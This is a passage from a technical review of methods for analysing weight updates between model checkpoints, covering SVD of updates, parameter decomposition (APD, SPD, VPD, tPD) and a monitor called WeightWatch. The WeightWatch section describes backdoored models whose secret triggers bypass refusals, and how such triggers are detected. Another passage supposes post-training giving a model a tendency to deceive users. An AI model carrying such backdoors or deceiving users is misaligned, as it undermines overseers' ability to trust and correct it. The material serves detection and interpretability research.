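$$\Delta W = s\,(B_{\text{new}}A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}A_{\text{old}}),$$

where $s$ is a constant. Its rank can be at most 32.

Across all 280 adapted matrices, the effective rank averaged 2.5. The matrix that changed most, an MLP matrix in layer 19, had 89% of its energy in a single direction. MLP matrices held 86.2% of the total energy, but they have more entries than the attention matrices and would hold more even if every entry had changed by the same amount. Within the MLPs, the gate matrices held 56.5% of the total and the "up" matrices held 18.7%, a difference that size cannot explain because the two have the same shape.

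*Correctness vs Efficiency* by Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) reports a very different pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. Starting from one supervised checkpoint, they trained separate models with looser and stricter rewards. The loosest reward accepted a program that passed the tests with small inputs, while the strictest required it to pass every test. On hard problems, looser rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, and stricter rewards led to more wrong answers. The difference between the loose and strict models' weights is high-rank, and its energy is spread almost evenly over most layers.

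These two results do not settle whether reinforcement learning tends to produce concentrated updates. The chess adapters were limited to 32 directions per matrix, while the coding models had no such limit. The chess study also compares a checkpoint with a later one trained from it, whereas the loose and strict coding models were trained separately from the same starting model. Changes common to both coding runs cancel out, and what remains may include random differences between the runs as well as the effect of the reward.

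Confusion also arises because some studies decompose the weights instead of the update. According to *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025), full fine-tuning mostly enlarges the top singular values of the weight matrices and turns the corresponding vectors towards the task, leaving the rest largely unchanged. If training raised a matrix's top singular value from 30 to 31 and changed nothing else, the update would have one nonzero singular value, equal to 1. A direction's prominence in the weights therefore doesn't show how much it contributes to the update.

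### Monitoring a model with singular vectors

If an update has a few prominent directions, one can look for the inputs that activate them. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) builds a monitoring method, WeightWatch, on this idea. In each layer, the method decomposes the updates to the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix, chosen because both write directly to the residual stream. It keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each update, for a total of 40 per layer.

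While the fine-tuned model runs, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For each direction, the method records the lowest and highest similarities so far. If any token in a new input has a similarity outside the recorded range, the method flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

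False alarms become rarer as more inputs widen the ranges. If $n$ ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The true rate can be much lower, because an unusual input often sets several records at once.

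The first test case was a model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning, so that it refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. One output direction from layer 4, only the twelfth largest in its matrix, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether the request was harmful or benign. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in activations, also separated the two groups when applied to 313 triggered prompts, but failed with ten.

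Zhong and Raghunathan then tested nine backdoor set-ups, made with LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned reinforcement learning. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations the first time they appeared. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges, and they report a much better result with other words. False-positive rates were 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary conversations and below 0.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

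The method was less consistent on unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose particular knowledge. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of those about harmful content in a model trained to block it. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged 36% of conversations about those subjects. It wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

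WeightWatch can also intervene by removing a direction from the activation $a$:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

In the third model, this restored 77% of the original performance on hazardous biology and 39% on computer security, with little effect on general knowledge. So the update had evidently left much of the biology and security knowledge in place. But this operation removes everything along $u_i$, including whatever the earlier model would have written there, while a rollback test removes only what the update added.

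Subtracting the base model's weights seems to matter for finding the right directions. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Naming what a direction responds to

A singular vector is an unlabelled list of thousands of numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan interpreted the directions of three released assistants (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) by running a million user conversations through each model. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest cosine similarity to it and the ten with the lowest, had GPT-5.1 summarise them in at most ten words, and counted keywords in the summaries.

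The word "refusal" appeared in about 5.5% of the summaries for Llama and Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. Llama had the most directions about mathematics. Qwen had 26 about emoji, compared with two for Llama and one for OLMo. Qwen was also the only model with directions about politics, some of them related to Chinese political essays. All three models had at least one direction about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. This could be checked for OLMo because its training data is public, and about 0.1% of the sampled fine-tuning examples concerned Midjourney.

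Other checks gave mixed results. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The direction counts correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji most, but not the gap between OLMo and Llama. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning data but produced no political directions. Zhong and Raghunathan correctly reply that training on a topic need not change behaviour, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check. However, their emoji test compares three finished assistants with each other. To show that Qwen's emoji use came from fine-tuning, one would compare Qwen with its own base model.

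About half of OLMo's and Llama's summaries, and two thirds of Qwen's, contained the word "multilingual", which may reflect the conversations as much as the updates. WeightWatch computes its directions without data but needs conversations to interpret them, so a backdoor will not show up in the summaries if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge a more basic limitation. Their method assumes that SVD gives the right directions, and it cannot handle superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and some features must partly share directions. Suppose that training teaches a matrix two equally strong new responses, with perpendicular input directions but output directions 45 degrees apart. SVD must return perpendicular output directions, so an auditor would see one dominant change instead of two equal ones. The first output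 direction would fall halfway between the two real ones and have 85% of the energy, and the second would match neither.

In models that link images to text, directions can be named without example inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) studies CLIP, whose image and text encoders share one vector space, so an output direction of the image encoder can be compared directly with the vectors for words. For each attention head, the method multiplies the value and output matrices, decomposes the product, and describes each output direction as a sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary. It favours concepts that are similar to each other as well as to the direction, which makes the description easier to read.

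One study fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flowers, pets or birds, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The singular vectors of the weights barely changed direction, whereas *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* reports that they reorient. But a language model judge rated most of the update's singular vectors as relevant to the new task. After training on flowers, the update's top singular vectors matched "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower", and after training on pets, they matched "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau".

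These readings are more specific than the keyword counts, and some evidence suggests that such labels match what a direction does. When Gentile and colleagues deleted directions labelled as backgrounds from the original CLIP, accuracy on the hardest group of bird photographs, where the background is misleading, rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. However, that experiment edited the pre-trained weights, so it does not show that the "alpine flowers" part of the later update improved flower recognition.

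### Why size is a poor guide to effect

Let $x$ be the activation that enters a matrix at some position in the text, and let $g$ be the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to the matrix's output there. To first order, adding part $i$ of the update changes the score by

$$\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot g).$$

The two checkpoints' weights give $\sigma_i$, $v_i$ and $u_i$, but the other two quantities depend on the prompt and the rest of the network. Even a part with 82% of the energy, as in the 3-by-3 example, has no effect if its input direction never occurs or if later layers don't use its output.

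In the coding models, for example, the energy of the weight difference is spread almost evenly over the layers, so a chart of energy by layer would give no reason to look at the middle ones. Yet Zheng and colleagues found that the effect of the difference is concentrated there. They swapped blocks of layers between the loose and strict models and measured how the failures changed. Swapping the middle half of the layers reproduced nearly the whole shift between slow programs and wrong ones, and swapping eight layers from the middle reproduced part of it.

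Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *S3*, compare energy and effect directly, using two versions of Qwen3-4B: Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning, and Thinking, which reasons at length first. They split the weight difference according to the singular directions of the Instruct weights $W_0$, not those of the difference itself. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the output and input directions that $W_0$ uses, the two components are

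$$\Delta W_\parallel = UU^\top \Delta W\, VV^\top, \qquad \Delta W_\perp = \Delta W - \Delta W_\parallel.$$

The meaning of $\Delta W_\perp$ depends on the shape of the matrix. A matrix with more columns than rows maps some input directions to zero, and $\Delta W_\perp$ makes the output depend on them. If a matrix has more rows than columns, its outputs have no component in some directions, and $\Delta W_\perp$ adds components there. For a square matrix of full rank, $\Delta W_\perp$ is zero.

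Ma and colleagues added each component to the Instruct model and measured how far the activations moved on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. $\Delta W_\parallel$ has much of the energy but accounts for far less of the movement. They then tested all four combinations on five sets of competition problems:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 54.1% | 8,280 |
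| Instruct + $\Delta W_\parallel$ | 58.6% | 8,891 |
| Instruct + $\Delta W_\perp$ | 70.2% | 15,071 |
| Thinking (both) | 70.3% | 20,269 |

For accuracy, $\Delta W_\perp$ has a sufficiency share of 0.99 and a rollback share of 0.72, while $\Delta W_\parallel$ has shares of 0.28 and 0.01. Ma and colleagues describe the model with only $\Delta W_\parallel$ as almost identical to Instruct, which understates its gain of 4.5 points. However, this gain overlaps with the gain from $\Delta W_\perp$, so removing $\Delta W_\parallel$ from the Thinking model barely lowers accuracy.

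It does change the length of the answers, by about 5,200 tokens, or a quarter. Adding the same component alone to Instruct lengthens answers by only about 600 tokens. The component therefore looks redundant when measured by accuracy, but it considerably affects how long the model reasons, mostly in combination with the other component.

Their suggested explanation uses the entropy of attention, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention over the text. They assume that earlier training had already brought this entropy to a local minimum with respect to the directions that $W_0$ uses. The gradient in those directions is then zero, so a small change along them has no first-order effect, while a change of the same size outside them can have one. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, but it illustrates how a large part of an update could have little effect if it lies in directions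 where the score is flat.

### What the weights can settle without a run

Some conclusions follow from the weights alone. If a matrix is identical in both checkpoints, the update has no component in it. If the update to a matrix has rank 16, any input perpendicular to the update's 16 input directions produces the same output as before. These conclusions apply to one matrix at a time, and updates in earlier layers may have changed its inputs.

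Comparing the directions of two updates is a less reliable way to tell whether they had the same effect on behaviour. Kshirsagar also trained a version of the chess model that reasons in words, using the same reward but a different starting checkpoint. Reinforcement learning eliminated false checkmates on the 100 test positions in both versions. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.034, which is higher than expected for unrelated updates of that size, but they were still nearly perpendicular.

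Kshirsagar concludes from the concentrated spectrum that a small number of targeted adjustments encode the chess model's improvement. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the remaining 11% of the energy in the layer 19 matrix, or an attention matrix that hardly changed, could matter more for legal moves. A sufficiency test on the top directions of all the matrices together, with a matched control, would check this.

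## Learning components from a model's own computation

SVD computes its directions from the numbers in a matrix, without regard to how the rest of the network uses them. The directions must also be perpendicular, so SVD can't return more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions. It trains a set of parts to add up to a model's weights and evaluates them by how the outputs change when some parts are missing. The methods described here offer a way to choose parts that reflects what the model computes, but they split the weights of one checkpoint, not an update, so they do not by themselves show what changed between two checkpoints.

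### Four requirements

The approach assumes that a network uses only some of its weights on any given input. A model completing a line of Python, for example, presumably doesn't use whatever it has stored about the capital of France.

First, the components must sum to the model's weights, so that one can load the sum of any subset into the original architecture and run it. Second, the model should need as few components as possible on any one input. Third, removing the components not needed on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Finally, each component should be as simple as possible, since otherwise the whole model could count as one component and trivially meet the other three conditions.

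The third requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose that, on some input, one component adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a laxer rule would treat both as unnecessary. The third requirement treats both as necessary, because removing only one shifts the logit.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a spurious decomposition that only the stricter rule excludes. It has a separate component for every text in the training set, built so that the model gives the right output for that text with that component alone. One last component makes the total equal the real weights. This decomposition is a lookup table, and one could build it without examining the network's internals. The stricter rule excludes it because leaving some of the supposedly unneeded components in place would ruin the output.

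### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each component was a full set of weights, so 100 components took 100 times the model's memory. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input, kept the top $k$ components, and trained their sum to reproduce the model's output. Nobody knows the right $k$ in advance for a real model, and even on toy models APD found the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Its importance estimates also had the inaccuracies of gradient attribution.

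*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, learns rank-one parts of individual weight matrices, called subcomponents, which take far less memory than APD's components. SPD trains small networks to predict how far each subcomponent can be reduced on a given input, then checks the predictions by reducing subcomponents by random amounts. This removes the need to choose a $k$ or rely on gradients. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones.

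Random reductions only test the average case, and with thousands of subcomponents they will rarely include the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could find combinations much more damaging than random ones, so their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), runs this search during training. It also adds a penalty to discourage subcomponents from serving several unrelated purposes. They were the first to apply this approach to a complete language model.

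### Subcomponents, importance scores and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l = \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top + R^l.$$

Each subcomponent reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$. The residual $R^l$ is whatever the learned subcomponents leave unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues call it a Δ-component, but it is unrelated to the difference between two checkpoints.

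A separate transformer, the causal importance network, is trained alongside the subcomponents. It takes in the activations entering every decomposed matrix and gives each subcomponent a score $g$ from 0 to 1, called its causal importance, at each position in the text. A score of 1 means that the subcomponent is needed there, and a score of 0 means that removing any fraction of it should not affect the output. The residual always has a score of 0.

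The scores set limits on how much of each subcomponent to remove. For a number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, the mask is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

and the masked matrix replaces each subcomponent with $m_c$ times itself. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g_c = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

Take the prompt "The princess lost". The original model first processes it as usual, which gives the activations and a probability for every possible next token, including "her". From the activations, the causal importance network computes a score for each subcomponent at each position. VPD then draws the numbers $r$ and builds the masked matrices, which differ from one position to the next because the scores do. At the last position, one small matrix might look like this:

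| Part | Contribution to the output | $g$ | $r$ | Mask | Masked contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent 1 | (4, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | (4, 0) |
| Subcomponent 2 | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | (0, 1.2) |
| Subcomponent 3 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Residual | (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.05, 0) |
| Sum | (5.1, 1) | | | | (4.45, 0.8) |

The matrix now outputs (4.45, 0.8) instead of (5.1, 1), and the altered vector passes through the rest of the network. This output is allowed to change as long as the final probabilities stay close to the original ones. If the probability of "her" drops sharply, training can raise the scores that were too low or reshape the subcomponents so that the same masks change the final probabilities less.

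### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the causal importance network together, to minimise a weighted sum of five losses. Two of them measure how much masking changes the output. For a batch of $B$ texts,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\, f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big), \qquad r \text{ uniform on } [0, 1].$$

Here $f$ gives the model's output probabilities, $W'(r)$ is the masked weights, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. In practice, one random draw per training step, applied to a random selection of the matrices, was enough.

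The adversarial loss has the same form but uses the worst masks that the scores permit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\, f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big).$$

Finding the true maximum would take too much computation, so an optimiser adjusts $r$ three times per training step to increase the loss. The next batch starts from the resulting $r$.

Giving every subcomponent a score of 1 would make both losses almost zero, so a third term penalises high scores:

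$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c} |g_{b,t,c}^l|^p,$$

where $T$ is the number of positions in each text. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of 0.1 costs 0.01 at the start and about 0.4 at the end, when a score of 1 still costs 1. By then the penalty nearly counts the nonzero scores, which pushes small ones to exactly zero.

This penalty does not stop two unrelated mechanisms from sharing a subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such sharing, with one role when the input pointed along $V_c$ and another when it pointed the opposite way. Their fourth term makes frequent use disproportionately expensive:

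$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l \log_2(1 + s_c^l), \qquad s_c^l = \sum_{b,t}|g_{b,t,c}^l|^p.$$

Leaving aside the factor $1/BT$, a subcomponent that is fully important at eight positions has a frequency penalty of $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$. If it is split into two subcomponents, each fully important at four of those positions, their combined frequency penalty is $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. The importance penalty is 8 in both cases, so the split lowers only the frequency penalty.

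The last term is the mean squared entry of the residual over all $N$ decomposed weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{residual}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}(R_{ij}^l)^2.$$

It encourages the subcomponents to sum to the weights without help from $R$. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{residual}}.$$

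The coefficients of the two sparsity penalties need tuning for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that they chose the best losses.

### Clustering into larger components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, perhaps in different matrices. To find these groups, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which components the model uses across a dataset. With $k$ groups, the cost is

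$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, n_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ matters and $n_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. Each use of a group costs $\log_2 k$ bits to name it, plus a charge $\alpha$ for each of its members. Merging two subcomponents saves names when they usually matter together but adds useless members when they don't. With 10,000 groups, merging two equally common subcomponents that coincide half the time lowers the cost only if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6.

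The algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merges a pair, usually one whose merger gives one of the lowest values of the objective it minimises. It keeps the grouping at the point where further merging would start to raise that value. Because it compares importance only at the same position in the text, it can miss attention mechanisms whose query part acts on one word and whose key part acts on another. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the clusters because individual subcomponents were usually interpretable.

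### Results on a small language model

They tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) had a nonzero score at any one position.

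The number of active subcomponents varies greatly between matrices. The 768 × 768 query matrix in the second layer has only 15. Each has rank one, so their sum has rank at most 15, and most of the matrix's directions probably belong to subcomponents that almost never matter, or to the residual.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the decomposition's loss on unseen text to see how much of the model it captures. The loss is lower when the actual next token is given a higher probability. They also worked out what fraction of its pre-training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

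| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no residual | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model built from the subcomponents with nonzero scores therefore predicts text about as well as the original did 12% of the way through pre-training. The decomposition's error, measured as loss, is about as large as the improvement from the remaining 88% of pre-training, so it could easily hide the effect of a small update between checkpoints.

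### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer, using only a few of its many learned features at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with either transcoders or the important VPD subcomponents. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the parts.

That comparison gave VPD an advantage because VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did this well only under the conditions used in training. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations containing errors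 from earlier transcoders. VPD's results barely changed, which is better evidence that it captures the layers' own computation.

VPD also seems less prone than transcoders to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into many narrow ones. In this test, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents by the stricter count, whether it was given half, one, two or four times the original number. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

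To test interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages in which a subcomponent was important and one in which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. After they discarded importance scores below 0.1, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final output. One subcomponent, for example, responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". However, decompositions from different random seeds match only partly, so even when a subcomponent has a clear label, there may be other reasonable ways to divide the weights.

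### What happens when subcomponents are removed

Removing a subcomponent is a better test of whether it matters than giving it an interpretable label. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent seem to direct attention to recent words. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing most others had little effect. All of the layer's query and key subcomponents have weights in more than one attention head, so treating each head as a separate component would have split this mechanism across components.

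Another test measured the probability of a closing angle bracket. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowered it from 0.547 to 0.158, removing a second one instead lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops sum to 0.69 but the joint drop is only 0.50, so the effects again do not add.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could predict the bracket. Fourteen were enough when all the others were completely absent, but the prediction failed under adversarial masks. When they trained the selection against such masks, on a related prediction, it needed 162 subcomponents. The set of 14 shows some of the main pathways but is a very incomplete explanation.

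Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work was done, gives a more readable example in its *Paper Summary*. In "the princess lost her crown", one pathway seems to carry information about gender forward from "princess". Another detects "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns such as "her".

The decomposition as a whole is still vulnerable to adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. The search can reduce each subcomponent only to the limit set by its score, so some scores were clearly too low.

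Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable. Suppose that 100 unused mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an activation at random. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but keeping only the 50 or so positive ones raises it to about 0.5. A mask tailored like this exploits noise and doesn't necessarily reveal an error in the decomposition. However, their evaluation used the same masks for 128 texts at once to make such tailoring difficult, so noise seems unlikely to explain all of the damage. They also expect that much greater robustness is possible.

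### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent has a known role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that strongly promoted the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

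For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to make the same change while preserving the model's behaviour on other text. An adapter trained on ten examples caused less disturbance near emoticons than the hand edit did, but more across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. They call the task cherry-picked because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

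The edit is good evidence that the read direction detects the start of an emoticon. It is weaker evidence about the model's original behaviour, because it replaced the subcomponent's write direction. Removing the subcomponent would show how much it contributed to ordinary emoticon predictions.

### Can the sum requirement allow a linear map to be split?

One objection to SPD is that it can discover little because its subcomponents must sum to the weights. If a matrix applies a linear map to many overlapping features, SPD may return the whole map rather than one part per feature.

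This can happen. Take three unit vectors $v_1, v_2, v_3$ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let the matrix be the identity. One can write the identity as

$$I = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top + v_3v_3^\top\big),$$

which has one part per feature. But for the input $v_1$, the first part supplies only two thirds of the output and the other two supply the rest. All three are needed on every feature, whereas two perpendicular parts would be enough to form the whole map. The importance penalty therefore gives no reason to prefer the three-way split.

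A nonlinear function can change the answer. Suppose a matrix with rows $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ sends these inputs to three hidden units, and the next step replaces negative values with zero. For the input $v_1$, the units receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. Splitting the matrix by row gives three parts. On $v_1$, removing any fraction of the second and third parts doesn't change the result, because their contributions become zero either way. Each input therefore needs only one part, and the three parts sum exactly to the original matrix, which has rank two.

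Defenders of SPD accept that it will sometimes return a whole linear map, but argue that this is correct when the network treats all the features alike. The objection is strongest for the output matrices of MLPs, because the residual stream gives them a direct linear path towards the model's output. VPD did find specialised subcomponents in those matrices, including the one for emoticons, but this doesn't settle how finely it should divide them.

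### Are the important mechanisms sparse?

A second worry is that both sparsity penalties favour parts that matter at few positions, but the mechanisms people most want to understand might matter at almost every position. For example, if post-training gave a model a tendency to deceive users, the parts responsible could be active throughout a conversation.

VPD can represent general mechanisms. For example, the query and key subcomponents for recent words are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. But the frequency penalty discourages subcomponents from being important at many positions, so training favours splitting a general mechanism when this doesn't harm reconstruction. These results come from a small model trained only to predict text from the Pile, so they don't show how VPD would handle a broad change in an assistant's character.

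### Cost and targeted decomposition

VPD also requires a lot of computation. The reported dimensions imply that the causal importance network has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. Training this network alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) estimates that decomposing the largest models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the results against.

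Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) decomposes only what the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. Running ordinary parameter decomposition on those inputs alone is not enough, because removing a learned part may then disrupt the model's behaviour on unrelated text. A narrow set of texts produces activations in only some directions, and training does not constrain what the learned parts do in the others.

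tPD avoids this by training on target texts and ordinary texts side by side. On target texts, the adversarial search can remove the residual, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it. On ordinary texts, the residual stays in place. Both kinds of text count towards the importance penalty, but the residual is exempt, so mechanisms that the target texts never use move into it. The residual is no longer a small leftover but holds most of the model.

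After checks on toy models and two short Python prompts, Vigouroux and Sharkey applied tPD to CSS, the language that styles web pages, in the same four-layer model. They recovered 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only those subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested. Many of the subcomponents are also used for other languages, so deleting all of them would not remove CSS ability alone. Deleting selected ones that rarely matter for other languages harmed CSS predictions and left predictions in those languages almost unchanged.

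They then used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, with the two Python prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as the only target texts. Programmers conventionally complete these with "np" and "pd". Deleting the subcomponents specific to one completion eliminated that completion and barely affected the model on other text. Without the ordinary texts in training, deleting any subcomponent had large side effects.

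In a stricter test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents and rescaled them. Afterwards, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside natural code. Training had not optimised for this result and they tried no other pairs, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the subcomponents link each library to its abbreviation.

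These are short, memorised phrases, though, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit. They also warn that if two mechanisms can each produce the same output, the decomposition may recover one and leave the other in the residual. Because tPD needs examples of the behaviour in advance, it can help explain a change between checkpoints that testers have already noticed, but it offers little help in finding one they have missed.

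## Describing fine-tuning in terms of learned components

If VPD has already split the earlier checkpoint into subcomponents whose roles are roughly known, one could try to describe further training in terms of them, for example by saying that this subcomponent became stronger, that one disappeared, and something new appeared in layer 3. No published study seems to have done this for two checkpoints of a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two versions of the idea as future work: projecting individual gradient steps onto the subcomponents, and running VPD on the "weight diff" that fine-tuning produces. The three designs below are therefore proposals, and nobody has shown that any of them works on a real update.

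### Fitting the update with existing subcomponents

The simplest design looks for the weighted sum of the earlier model's subcomponents that comes closest to the update:

$$\Delta W = \sum_c a_c\, U_c V_c^\top + E.$$

A least-squares fit picks the coefficients $a_c$ that minimize the sum of the squared entries of the remainder $E$. Each subcomponent has a scale of 1 in the earlier weights, so its scale in the later weights is $1 + a_c$. A coefficient of 0.5 means training made the subcomponent 50% stronger, −1 means training removed it, and −2 means training reversed its sign.

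Take a matrix with two subcomponents and this update:

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best coefficients are −1 and 0, which leave

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of the update sum to 1.25 and those of the remainder to 0.25, so 20% is left over. Training removed the first subcomponent, left the second unchanged, and made some other change, which the remainder represents.

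The remainder may matter more than its 20% share suggests. For the input (1, 0), the update adds (−1, 0) to the output, and the fit accounts for all of it. For the input (0, 1), the update adds (0.5, 0), all of which comes from the remainder. The size of each part doesn't show how much it affects behaviour. To find out which part changes the behaviour, one would have to add the fitted part and the remainder to the earlier model separately.

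A remainder can also be interpreted in several ways. In the example, it reads from the same direction as $P_2$ and writes to the same direction as $P_1$, so training may have connected two things the model already had. The fit could allow for this by including every pairing of a known read direction with a known write direction. But the four pairings here can form any 2 × 2 matrix, so the remainder would be zero whatever training had done, and the good fit would not be evidence of what changed.

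A large remainder may equally come from a small adjustment to a known subcomponent. If training turns a subcomponent's read direction by 20 degrees without changing its length, the fit gives a coefficient of −0.06 and leaves 97% of the update's energy in the remainder. The remainder may also contain changes to mechanisms that the original decomposition missed, or weight changes that don't affect behaviour.

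In a real model, the remainder is likely to be very large. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in use, while the matrices it covers have about 28 million entries, so on average the fit could capture at most about 0.04% of a random update's energy. A fit that captured 5% would be far better than chance but would still leave 95% unexplained.

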